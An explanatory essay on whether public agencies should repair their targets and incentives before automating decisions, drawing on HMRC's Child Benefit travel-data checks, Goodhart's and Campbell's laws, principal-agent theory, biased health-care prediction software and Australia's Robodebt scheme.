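# Must Public Bodies Fix Their Incentives Before They Automate?

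## What is the dispute about?

Public bodies such as tax offices, welfare agencies and police forces work to budgets, targets and performance figures. Many also use software to check claims, choose whom to investigate, and draft or make decisions. These targets affect what the software does. An office that earns credit for every payment it stops, and loses nothing when it stops one wrongly, has reason to want software that stops many payments. Some officials and researchers think such an office should fix its incentives before it automates anything. Others expect automation to expose the bad practice and force someone to correct it.

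### The Child Benefit case

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. People who move abroad generally lose the right to it, but HMRC had no reliable way of spotting those who left without telling it. In August 2025 it began using airline passenger data on a large scale as a new way to find them. The Home Office compared the data with Child Benefit records and gave HMRC the names of claimants who seemed to have been away for twelve weeks or more. HMRC staff suspended their payments and wrote to ask them for proof of residence. By October they had done this to 23,794 people.

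HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in September 2026 that about 14,400 of the roughly 23,700 claimants whose cases had closed were eligible for the money (Marks, 2026). Some had booked a flight and cancelled it. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home over the land border from Ireland.

HMRC's own figures were poorly suited to showing this. The National Audit Office, in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), found that HMRC tracked compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented, but had no direct metric or target for what claimants went through. HMRC could report £60 million in gross savings, but not how long eligible families waited on average to get their payments back. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

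Incentives probably don't explain all of this. HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 under much the same performance measures and confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, compared with 38% in the first rollout. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone.) The main difference in procedure was the timing of a payroll check. In the pilot, experienced staff looked for signs that a claimant still had a job in Britain before suspending any payments. For the rollout, HMRC was short of staff and had to use temporary workers. It judged the check too hard for them and moved it to the end of the process, so it no longer protected claimants from wrongful suspension. Incentives help explain why nobody considered how this would affect claimants, but so does the lack of a single senior official in charge.

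HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, made every decision to open an enquiry, suspend a payment or end a claim. If it now proposed to let software suspend payments, the idea would look attractive on HMRC's figures. It had expected this exercise and some smaller ones to return about £14 for every £1 spent. Marks now expects savings below the £350 million that the government forecast in its 2024 Budget, and HMRC is working on ways to limit the shortfall, including a search over a longer period of travel history, with added safeguards. Should an agency in that position automate, and if so, what should it change first?

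### Incentives, metrics and two laws about them

In this debate, an incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for an organisation or its staff, such as a budget rule, target, bonus, penalty or contract term. An unusually clear example is the WISeR pilot in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, which began on 1 January 2026, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Private firms use AI to review requests for certain treatments, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays them a share of the spending that their denials avert, adjusted for accuracy and timeliness. The contract partly counters this incentive by paying a firm nothing for a denial if the provider resubmits the request and wins approval within 120 days, as the National Law Review explains.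 The digital-rights group EFF objects that the scheme still gives firms a financial reason to deny care, while CMS answers that a qualified clinician must review every denial.

A metric is a number used to judge performance, such as losses prevented. A target is a level of a metric that a body or person has to reach, such as the British government's usual expectation that fraud and error work will return at least £3 for every £1 spent. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. The Child Benefit exercise relied on two proxies. Losses prevented stood in for paying the right people the right amount, and a missing return flight stood in for emigration. Gaming means improving a metric without advancing the goal behind it, or while harming that goal. The National Audit Office describes no gaming at HMRC, but a metric can do damage even when nobody cheats,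 because staff attend to what it covers and neglect the rest.

Two laws from the 1970s describe what happens to a number once people's fortunes depend on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated one of them in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon ...". Goodhart had central banks in mind. Several had begun to set policy by a measure of the money supply, each choosing the one that had moved most steadily with national income and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart meant the law as a "humorous, throwaway line", according to the first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The account also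 makes a less familiar point that matters for public agencies, which is that an authority that has set a target wants to show success and may ignore it when others manipulate the result.

The version of Goodhart's law most people know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and it is too sweeping. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* notes that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, which introduced modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed all targets.

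The American psychologist Donald Campbell went further. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a paper from 1976 that a journal later reprinted, Campbell (2011) held that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His examples include police forces that superiors judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. The clearance rate rose. It told the public less about crime than before, and it had also bent the sentencing. Goodhart's law covers only the loss of information. The damage to the work itself, which Campbell added, is the greater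 worry when an agency builds the metric into software. (Economists have a formal model of how effort drains towards whatever an employer measures.)

### Three kinds of automation

Automation here means using software to carry out some or all steps of an official decision or service. The oldest kind matches data by fixed rules. For example, if travel records show that someone was away for twelve weeks, the software sends their name to HMRC. Anyone who can see the rule can dispute it. The agency's incentives affect which threshold it chooses and what checks, if any, it makes between a match and a penalty.

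In predictive scoring, a program learns from past cases which features went with some outcome, such as confirmed fraud, and gives each new case a score. The agency's priorities shape which outcome it chooses to predict and the score at which it acts. Spanish police use such a score in cases of gender-based violence. *Governing with AI*, a policy brief by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, reports that officers followed it 95% of the time, although it was supposed to be one input among several. At that rate, there is little difference between software that advises and software that decides.

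The newest kind are language models, which read and write ordinary text, and agents, which are models that can take a series of steps, such as opening a file, looking up a record and drafting a decision, without being told each one. An agency steers them mostly by writing instructions and choosing which outputs to approve. Many of the public uses are still clerical. Régis and colleagues describe the Canadian government using an AI platform to translate and summarise 11,000 submissions to a consultation, and Singapore running chatbots across several public services. They add that some governments have begun to explore AI as a substitute for core functions of the state. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* reports that in 2023, 70% of the countries it covered had used AI to improve internal processes, but only 33% had used it to improve how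 they design and carry out policy.

### Three positions

The strict reform-first view is that no public body should automate a decision until it has repaired the incentives around that decision. Its supporters usually cite Michael Hammer, an American management consultant. In *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate*, Hammer (1990) complained that companies used computers to speed up old procedures that should have been eliminated. His best-known case is Ford, which employed more than 500 people in North America to pay suppliers and hoped that new computers would cut the number by a fifth. Then its managers found that Mazda did the job with five. Ford stopped asking for invoices. A clerk at the loading dock checked each delivery against an order in a database, the computer matched three items of information instead of the fourteen that accountants had matched, and Ford paid the supplier.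 Where Ford put this in place, it cut the staff by 75%. The US Congress wrote a similar rule, to reform procedures before automating them, into a 1996 statute on federal computing.

Hammer's evidence supports the strict view less strongly than the subtitle suggests. The database made Ford's new procedure possible, so the reform and the computing came together. Mutual Benefit Life, an insurer, changed pay and job ratings because the redesigned jobs no longer fitted the old scheme, which is nearly the reverse of fixing incentives first. Hammer also wrote about firms, whose accounts show the loss when badly served customers leave, whereas a family wrongly cut off from Child Benefit has no other supplier to turn to.

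Of recent policy papers, the one by Régis and colleagues comes closest to the strict view. They write that public bodies should consider automating a process only after redesigning it, and that otherwise AI is more likely to entrench an administration's faults than to fix them. But the redesign they describe covers institutions and procedures in general, and incentives are at most one part of it. They also call it a mistake to wait until every risk is gone, and recommend starting with small, closely watched projects.

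The catalyst view holds that automation itself exposes bad practice and forces reform. To automate a decision, an agency has to write down rules that its staff had applied by habit. The software then records every case and applies the same rule to thousands of people at once, so a fault once scattered among many offices appears as a pattern. Supposedly, someone with power over the agency then sees the pattern and makes the agency change. The OECD's chapter lists real-time monitoring and better accountability among the benefits of AI in government, and inaction among the risks. These are pieces of the catalyst argument, though the chapter does not quite make it.

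The Child Benefit case partly supports the catalyst view. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, HMRC had brought back a payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. When it restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to reply before suspending any payments. But the alarm came from claimants who telephoned, members of Parliament and journalists, not from the data matching. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* contains some of that reporting. HMRC's overall count of Child Benefit complaints did not rise. HMRC also changed its procedure much sooner than its metrics. In June 2026 the National Audit Office still had to recommend that HMRC measure claimants' experience alongside compliance, and in September Marks promised to carry out all the Office's recommendations.

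That advice is a good statement of the conditional view, which holds that some repairs must come before automation while others can proceed alongside it. The auditors told HMRC not to let this experience deter it from trying new methods, and to change its governance and metrics as it went. Hoskins (2025), in *An Old Challenge in the New Era*, gives a reason for compromise. He attributes the public sector's long record of failed technology more to institutions than to machines, because politicians gain more from announcing an exciting project than from years of patient work on an organisation's abilities. But he regards this as a by-product of something worth having, since elected leaders ought to respond to what the public cares about. If some bad incentives come with democracy, public bodies that must remove them all before automating will never automate.

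Defenders of the strict view can reply that AI programmes bring in bad incentives of their own. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) makes this complaint about the British government's projected savings of £45 billion a year from digitisation. The committee of MPs argues that such projections encourage officials to believe that over-optimism will be rewarded more than achievement and honesty. An agency that starts to automate under these incentives may find them harder to fix later.

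### What would count as evidence

All three positions make claims about safety. Here, an automated decision process is safe if it makes few wrongful decisions and the agency finds them quickly and corrects them. Stopping a payment to someone entitled to it counts as wrongful even if the money arrives later. The first Child Benefit rollout made too many wrongful decisions. HMRC noticed the problem tolerably quickly, about a month after scaling up. It had finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, with arrears paid. That pace is respectable for a government office, though still a long wait for a family short of cash.

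"Few" has to mean few compared with the practice that automation replaces. About half of the people HMRC investigates in its other Child Benefit enquiries turn out to be eligible, so the older methods also trouble many honest claimants. Safety is also not the only thing that matters. An agency could avoid all wrongful denials by never checking anyone, but HMRC already loses about £270 million a year to fraud and error in Child Benefit.

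The strongest support for the strict view would be cases in which agencies ran similar software under different incentives and the harm varied with the incentives. The view would be weaker if wrongful decisions fell after agencies with poor metrics automated, or if fixing the incentives took so long that mistakes made by hand in the meantime outweighed those the fix prevented. HMRC's pilot and rollout are mild evidence against it, because they had similar measures but different results.

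To establish the catalyst view, its supporters need cases where an agency changed the incentive itself because of records the automation produced, and where the old paper process would have left the fault hidden. Public scandals alone are not enough. Faults that stayed visible for years without repair would be strong evidence against the view, as would repairs that happened only because of courts and reporters.

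The conditional view is the hardest of the three to test, because "some repairs first" can be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards. Its supporters therefore need to name the repairs in advance. The National Audit Office's findings suggest some candidates: a named official accountable for the whole process, a new risk assessment whenever the staffing or the checks change, and a measure of harm to claimants that managers see alongside the savings. If programmes that had these at launch did no better than programmes that added them after a failure, the conditional view would be wrong that the repairs must come first, and the catalyst view would look much stronger.

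## How does automation change the harm a bad metric does?

A welfare office that judges its staff by the money they recover will probably treat some people badly with or without computers. Whether it has to fix the metric before it automates depends on what software does to that harm, which might grow, shrink or simply arrive faster. This section starts with how the harm arises when people do the work, because economists have a fairly exact account of that.

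### Why measured work crowds out the rest

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it, but the two want somewhat different things and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. Government contains a chain of these relationships, in which voters rely on ministers, ministers on agencies, and agencies on their staff.

The obvious remedy is to pay for results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. It discusses a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of what the tests covered.

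In a benefits office version of the model, an official divides attention between checking that claims are correct (t₁) and recovering overpaid money (t₂). The office can measure recoveries, x, with some error, but it can't measure checking. It pays a wage of αx + β, where α is the bonus per unit recovered and β is a flat salary. The strain of the work depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so attention to one task takes attention from the other. Up to a point, the official doesn't mind working and will do so without a bonus.

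When α is zero, the official works as many hours as they are willing to and doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so they follow the manager's instructions. When α is positive, the official earns a bonus only for time spent on recovery, so they stop checking. If recoveries are worthless without checking, it is best to pay no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom illustrate this with home renovation, where contracts seldom reward prompt completion even though delays are common and easy to measure. A homeowner who paid for speed would get less courtesy and less attention to detail.

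Real officials respond less mechanically than this, and the general version of the model gives less extreme results. If careful checking makes recovery easier, a bonus for recovery can improve both. But when the tasks compete, the harder it is to measure one of them, the weaker the reward on the other should be. Most officials already draw a flat salary, but budgets, promotions and a minister's attention can play the role of α even when nobody pays a bonus. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), described a similar widening of the theory, from pay alone to all the instruments a firm uses to steer people who have many tasks.

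One remedy in the 1991 paper resembles automation. An employer can put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong rewards and the other tasks into a second job with weak rewards. Having software recover debts while people check claims would divide the work in this way. But checking protects a claimant only if it comes before the penalty, and HMRC's delayed payroll check came after it.

### When acting becomes cheap

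The multitask model depends on staff attention being scarce, and software greatly reduces the attention some tasks need. That should free staff for checking, but whether an agency uses them that way depends on the consequences it faces for its mistakes, as an invented example illustrates.

A debt agency has a list of people who may owe it money. Pursuing a true debt brings the agency 1,000. Pursuing a false one costs the agency only the handling of the case, but does the citizen 1,500 of harm through distress and lost income and time. Suppose p is the chance that a debt is real and c is the cost of handling it. An agency that counts only its own revenue and costs pursues the debt when 1000p > c. If it also counted the citizen's loss, it would pursue the debt only when 1000p − 1500(1 − p) > c, or p > (1500 + c)/2500.

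| Cost of handling a case | Agency pursues when p is above | Threshold if it counts the harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (by hand) | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 5 (by software) | 0.005 | 0.602 | 0.597 |

For 1,000 people with p = 0.01, the agency would spend 300,000 by hand to recover 10,000, so it leaves them alone. With software, it would spend only 5,000, so it pursues them and comes out 5,000 ahead, while 990 people who owe nothing lose a total of 1,485,000. Nobody has become greedier and the metric is the same, but the cost of handling a case had been a crude safeguard, and automation removed it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known real programme of automated debt-raising.

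A government would have to charge the automated agency about 421 for every false debt to hold it to its old threshold of 0.30. Actual charges can be far lower. By April 2026, HMRC's compensation for the Child Benefit errors had come to roughly 22 pence for each eligible claimant it later counted, although a delayed Child Benefit payment is a smaller harm than the false debt in the example.

If the agency bears the full 1,500, the same fall in costs opens no gap between its own threshold and the one that counts the harm. Cheaper handling lets it take on cases between 0.602 and 0.72, which were unprofitable only because of the handling costs. More people may still receive false demands, since between 28% and 40% of the debts in that range are not real. The money recovered outweighs their losses, but they are compensated only if the agency pays them the 1,500 rather than just including it in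 a calculation.

When acting on a case becomes cheaper, the agency also has less reason to check it first. Suppose the probability p that a debt is real is 0.65, and a perfect check could settle the question. The check saves the agency only the cost of handling the 35% of cases that are false, so it is worth up to 105 when a case costs 300 to handle, and 1.75 when a case costs 5. If the citizen's loss is counted too, the check is worth about 527, even with software. An agency that ignores this loss will therefore check too little, much as it would if it earned a bonus on recoveries.

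Few agencies would set the threshold as low as 0.005, because they have to answer to courts, newspapers and their own staff as well as manage their accounts. Software can also improve accuracy, which is a serious argument for automating first. A program that could tell real debts from false ones almost perfectly would leave few doubtful cases to pursue, whatever the threshold. But accuracy costs money, and an agency that bears none of the harm from its mistakes has little to gain by paying for it.

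### Officials who softened the rules

The debt example treats an agency as if one person ran it. In older agencies, many officials applied the rules to citizens, and they had discretion, the freedom to judge a case on its facts. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how officials in two Dutch agencies lost most of that discretion.

Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the students. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided,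 and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

Dutch speeding fines changed faster. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if someone showed that a traffic sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras recorded the offence, a central office issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. At first, the notice did not include the office's telephone number.

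Bovens and Zouridis wrote about laws, not performance targets, and two agencies are a small sample, but their reasoning applies fairly well to targets. A clerk who thinks a recovery target is unfair can work slowly on a hopeless case or lose a file. Software applies the target every time, so a rule that was tolerable because people partly ignored it can become intolerable even though the rule stays the same.

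By limiting officials' discretion, automation removes some opportunities to cheat as well as some opportunities for mercy. Officials sometimes used that discretion unfairly. Dutch officials gave one girl a smaller grant than a boy would have had because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department refused a student who had arrived by car. Discretion also makes it possible to game a metric. The police in Campbell's example could raise their clearance rate only because they were free to bargain with burglars over confessions.

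Automation also leaves a good deal of discretion to the people who design the system. They have to turn vague legal terms into definitions that a computer can apply, and in the student grant system they interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. The remedies Bovens and Zouridis propose include publishing the decision rules and adding hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when its result is unjust. Hardship clauses restore some of the mercy lost through automation, but only for people who know that they can ask.

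### The convenient proxy

A predictive program learns to forecast an outcome, which programmers call its label. It is tempting to choose an outcome that is already recorded in a database.

In the 2010s, American hospitals and insurers used commercial software to pick out patients for programmes that gave the very ill extra nursing and appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used product's inputs, its predictions and the outcome it was trained to predict, and the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The software was supposed to find the people with the greatest need for care, but it predicted how much their care would cost.

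The algorithm predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and White patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include trouble getting to a clinic, mistrust of doctors, and bias among doctors. At the score that put patients forward automatically, Black patients therefore had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients above that score from 17.7% to 46.5%.

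Human review corrected little of this. Doctors saw additional information about many of the patients and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing those another model predicted to be sickest would have made it 26.9%.

This did not require a bad motive. Cost is easy to measure, it rises with illness, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, and they see the same risk in policing software, which predicts recorded crime and so partly predicts where the police have been looking. A public agency might similarly train a program on its own past findings of fraud. Such a proxy is only one of several influences on staff when it appears in a manager's quarterly report, but it shapes every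 score a program produces when the program is trained to predict it.

### Secrecy about design

Outsiders can seldom find this kind of fault without seeing the label. Agencies and their suppliers usually defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a rule they knew, or that competitors would copy the design. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that either worry can be genuine, but add that both are very convenient for a decision-maker with something to hide.

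In their account, a public agency is an agent of the public, and automation moves its self-interested choices to when someone designs or buys the system. The agency may spend too little on accuracy, because few outsiders can tell how much better the system could have been. Or it may work hard to avoid the mistakes its supervisors notice and neglect the rest. If the design is secret, the public can't see these choices, only the individual decisions that the system produces.

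Cofone and Strandburg propose to look first at the pattern of errors, which an agency can publish without helping anyone to cheat. They see little cause for suspicion if a system makes few mistakes of any kind, but if it makes many of every kind, the agency should have to justify using it at all. Between these extremes are systems that err mostly in one direction. Wrongly denying food assistance to a family in need almost certainly does more harm than wrongly granting it to a family that could manage, so a sensible but imperfect system would err towards granting it. If the system errs towards denial, the agency should have to explain why, and disclose more of the design if the explanation is poor. Cofone and Strandburg are especially suspicious when one group suffers most of the harmful errors. An official error rate may cover only some mistakes, however. The payment error rate in American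 food assistance, for example, concerns money paid in the wrong amount.

As Cofone and Strandburg say, a lopsided pattern is a reason to ask questions but proves nothing by itself. They are less careful with one of their own examples, the crime-prediction program PredPol. They cite false alarm rates of 99.4% to 99.9% and blame police departments for complaining about missed crimes but not about wrong predictions. That may be part of the reason, but any program that predicts the place and time of a rare event will usually be wrong.

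An agency also has to know about its wrongful denials before it can publish them, and its usual metrics may not reveal them, as at HMRC. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly than usual. It would be better for someone outside the agency to draw the sample, because the agency has a reason to game an error rate that can trigger an investigation.

The debt agency in the example would fail this test because, among people for whom p was 0.01, it sent 99 false demands for every true one.

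### The case for explicit objectives

The opposing argument begins with how hard it is to learn why a person made a decision. An official who has refused a claim unfairly may lie about the reason or may not know it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about American discrimination law, and much of it also applies to metrics.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people often confuse. The trainer takes past data and an objective, such as finding the salespeople who will bring in the most revenue, and produces the screener, which scores each applicant. An investigator can ask what data and exact objective the trainer received. The investigator can also change one fact about an applicant, run the screener again and see whether the score changes. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that reading the code will not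 reveal what a program will do, but anyone with access can run it as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun an official's past decision with a different claimant.

Software of this kind is also consistent. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of officials' decisions improved strongly when expert systems, which are programs that encode legal rules, fully supported the decision-making. Most of the errors came where the support was incomplete and staff trusted it anyway. Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles in *Digital discretion* and concluded that computerised discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

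Automation also requires an agency to state its goal. Making objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that had been implicit and obscure, according to the summary of Coyle and Weller (2020), *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*. In the debt agency, somebody has to type in a threshold, and typing 0.005 puts on record that the agency will pursue a person even if 199 out of 200 people like them owe nothing. A team of officials could drift into the same policy without anyone stating it.

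A well-chosen objective can do a lot of good. Kleinberg and colleagues report a study of pretrial jailing in New York, which found that using an algorithm to rank defendants by risk could in principle have let the courts jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine in ten of those in jail, would have gained most.

All this depends on someone keeping the training data and design records and letting others examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their argument therefore supports the catalyst view less strongly than it first appears to, because automation makes the inspection possible but a separate reform is needed to ensure it happens.

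Diane Coyle raised a different difficulty in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, also from 2020. Many policies survive because their supporters never had to agree on a purpose. A government can set rules for emergency business loans without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get its money back, but someone has to decide before software can choose the borrowers. Coyle accepts that more openness about aims might be healthy in the end, but thinks it naive to expect openness to settle the conflict where people distrust the institution. Coyle advises making institutions trustworthy again before machines make the decisions, which is close to the reform-first view.

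### When explicit objectives lead to correction

The health-care software improved after outsiders examined it. Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they tried a new label that combined predicted illness with predicted cost. Black patients had originally had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and the new label cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The change required no new statistical method, whereas it would be hard to change what thousands of doctors notice about their patients with such a small edit.

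But the objective had been explicit for years, and nobody had corrected it. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used programs of this type, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. The reviewers could see the objective and shared it. The researchers found the fault because they also had medical records, which showed how ill people were, and because they chose to compare illness with cost.

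It probably also helped that the manufacturer had a reputation to protect, and nothing suggests that a better label threatened its income. The debt agency would give up revenue by moving its threshold from 0.005 to 0.602. Its managers chose the current threshold, so they would learn nothing new from being shown it. They would need pressure from someone who could cut their budget, overrule them or penalize them.

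In 2020, strong public pressure made the British government withdraw an algorithm for grading pupils. Exams had been cancelled during the pandemic, and the algorithm gave most weight to matching each school's results from earlier years. According to Coyle, it marked down thousands of pupils, especially at state schools in poorer areas, but spared small classes, which are common in private schools. The government had not announced its aim of preventing grade inflation school by school, so statisticians had no chance to warn it in advance. After a few days of uproar, it replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' predictions. The pupils had all received their grades at about the same time, with university places at stake, whereas people who lose a benefit one by one, in different towns, have a much harder time finding each other. Even here, the withdrawal did not settle the conflict between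 holding grades steady and treating each pupil fairly.

Some harm has little to do with the objective. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model a service that ranks people by category and helps the highest category first. In their model, even when everyone within a category has an equal chance of help, the relative gap between social groups can grow without limit as the budget shrinks, because groups are spread unevenly across the categories. An auditor who inspected such a program for a biased objective would find nothing to correct. The remedy would be a larger budget or a different way of sharing it, and neither is a decision for the people who run the software. Coyle and Weller similarly argue that some of the hardest problems in explaining machine learning concern the accountability of the organisations that use it, not the technology.

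## What happened when agencies automated under pressure to save or recover money?

Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan behaved almost like the invented debt agency, which pursued nearly hopeless cases because software made it cheap to do so. Each was under pressure to save or recover money and let software select whom to pursue. The agencies in Australia and Michigan also let software determine what many people owed.

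### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax data to look for overpayments to current and former benefit claimants, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The department delivered benefits through an agency, Centrelink, but a separate Department of Social Services made the policy.

Priergaard, in *Not my debt* (2024), argues that this division helped cause the scheme. Every year, ministers and the central departments that run the budget told agencies to cut spending and offset the cost of anything new with savings elsewhere. A department that makes policy can meet such a demand by redesigning a benefit. One that only delivers benefits can only work more efficiently or enforce the rules more strictly, according to ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, a summary of Priergaard's research. Officials had therefore added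 enforcement measures almost every year for about three decades, and by 2015 they were asking only which one to add next.

The department also faced a large bill for modernising Centrelink's computers. The work began with the 2015 budget and went on to cost more than A$1 billion, and the government said that the welfare portfolio would cover it from existing resources. Whiteford (2021), in *Debt by design*, suggests that Robodebt arguably helped pay for the upgrade. The same budget counted on net savings of A$1.7 billion from the scheme over five years. In late 2016 the government announced a larger package with net savings of A$3.7 billion. Once a budget includes such savings, anyone who wants to stop the scheme has to find the money elsewhere.

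Australia had matched benefit records with tax data since 1991. When the two disagreed, an officer examined the case and collected pay records from employers before deciding whether the person owed anything. The new scheme removed this step for most cases and sent people to a website to explain the discrepancy themselves. If they did not reply, the software calculated a debt. The old method could not have produced the savings. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that officials expected 867,000 interventions over three years, while the department had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year.

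The software's calculation was wrong because it took a person's annual earnings from tax office records and divided them by 26 to get a fortnightly figure. Centrelink paid benefits each fortnight according to what the person actually earned in that fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. (These figures are invented, and the rule is simpler than Australia's.) A student works for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. For the other half she has no job, truthfully reports no income and receives $500 a fortnight. The software divides her annual pay of $26,000 evenly across the year, so it counts her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work.

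| The 13 fortnights on benefit | Using her actual pay | Using her average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | 500 | 75 |
| Benefit due in total | 6,500 | 975 |
| Apparent debt | 0 | 5,525 |

She owes nothing, but the software asks her to return 85% of what she received.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many claimants don't. In 2018, pay varied from one period to the next for about a quarter of all Australian employees and 51% of casual workers, according to Whiteford. Since the 1980s, governments had used benefit rules to encourage claimants to take part-time work, and the scheme penalised people for doing so. Nearly 70% of the debts involved full or partial averaging. Some of the people charged with these debts may well have owed something, but averaging could not show how much.

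Failing to respond was also weak evidence that someone owed money. Of the reviews that produced a debt between 2016 and 2019, 52% concerned people who no longer received any payment, so they had little reason to keep their address up to date with Centrelink. Others paid, partly because they could not get old pay records, as the first reviews went back to 2010.

In November 2014, before the cabinet approved the scheme, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Mark Withnell, a senior manager in the delivery department, then told officials at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging. In its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell knew and intended that averaging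 would be central, and it called this deception serious corrupt conduct. The Commission also thought it possible that colleagues had persuaded Withnell by late February 2015 that the scheme needed no new law.

The full scheme began in July 2016, and by December the press was reporting claimants' complaints about false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The anti-corruption commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman about the 2014 advice. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled five times in 2017 that the department could not enforce a debt based only on annual income. The government did not renew his membership that September, and the scheme continued.

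Much of the harm came after these warnings. In figures from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), roughly four in five of about 1.15 million reviews date from early 2017 or later. By then, according to the Royal Commission that later investigated, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent.

Averaging ended only after a lawsuit. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, brought a case for a former student in early 2019, but the department avoided a ruling by dropping the debt. A second former student, Amato, learned of a debt of just over A$3,200 when the government took her tax refund. After she sued, Centrelink asked her employers for her pay records, a step it had given up, and the debt fell to A$1.48. In November 2019 the Federal Court ruled averaging unlawful. The government had conceded the point a week before the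 trial, about three years after the first press reports.

A year later the government settled a class action, agreeing to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people, pay A$112 million in compensation and cancel A$398 million in debts. Santow and Sacher (2026) put the eventual cost to taxpayers of addressing the injustice at about A$2 billion, more than the savings forecast for the scheme in the first budget.

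### How much Australia has repaired

A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. In its July 2023 report, the commission described officials who went to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings" (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The commission made 56 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them, some only in principle.

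Priergaard considers these recommendations insufficient. They concentrate on legal process and oversight, and in Priergaard's view they leave in place the yearly demand for offsetting savings and the division between policy and delivery. In *The Robodebt Royal Commission Starts Today* (2022), Priergaard similarly warned against punishing individuals while keeping a system that gives governments and officials every incentive to add enforcement.

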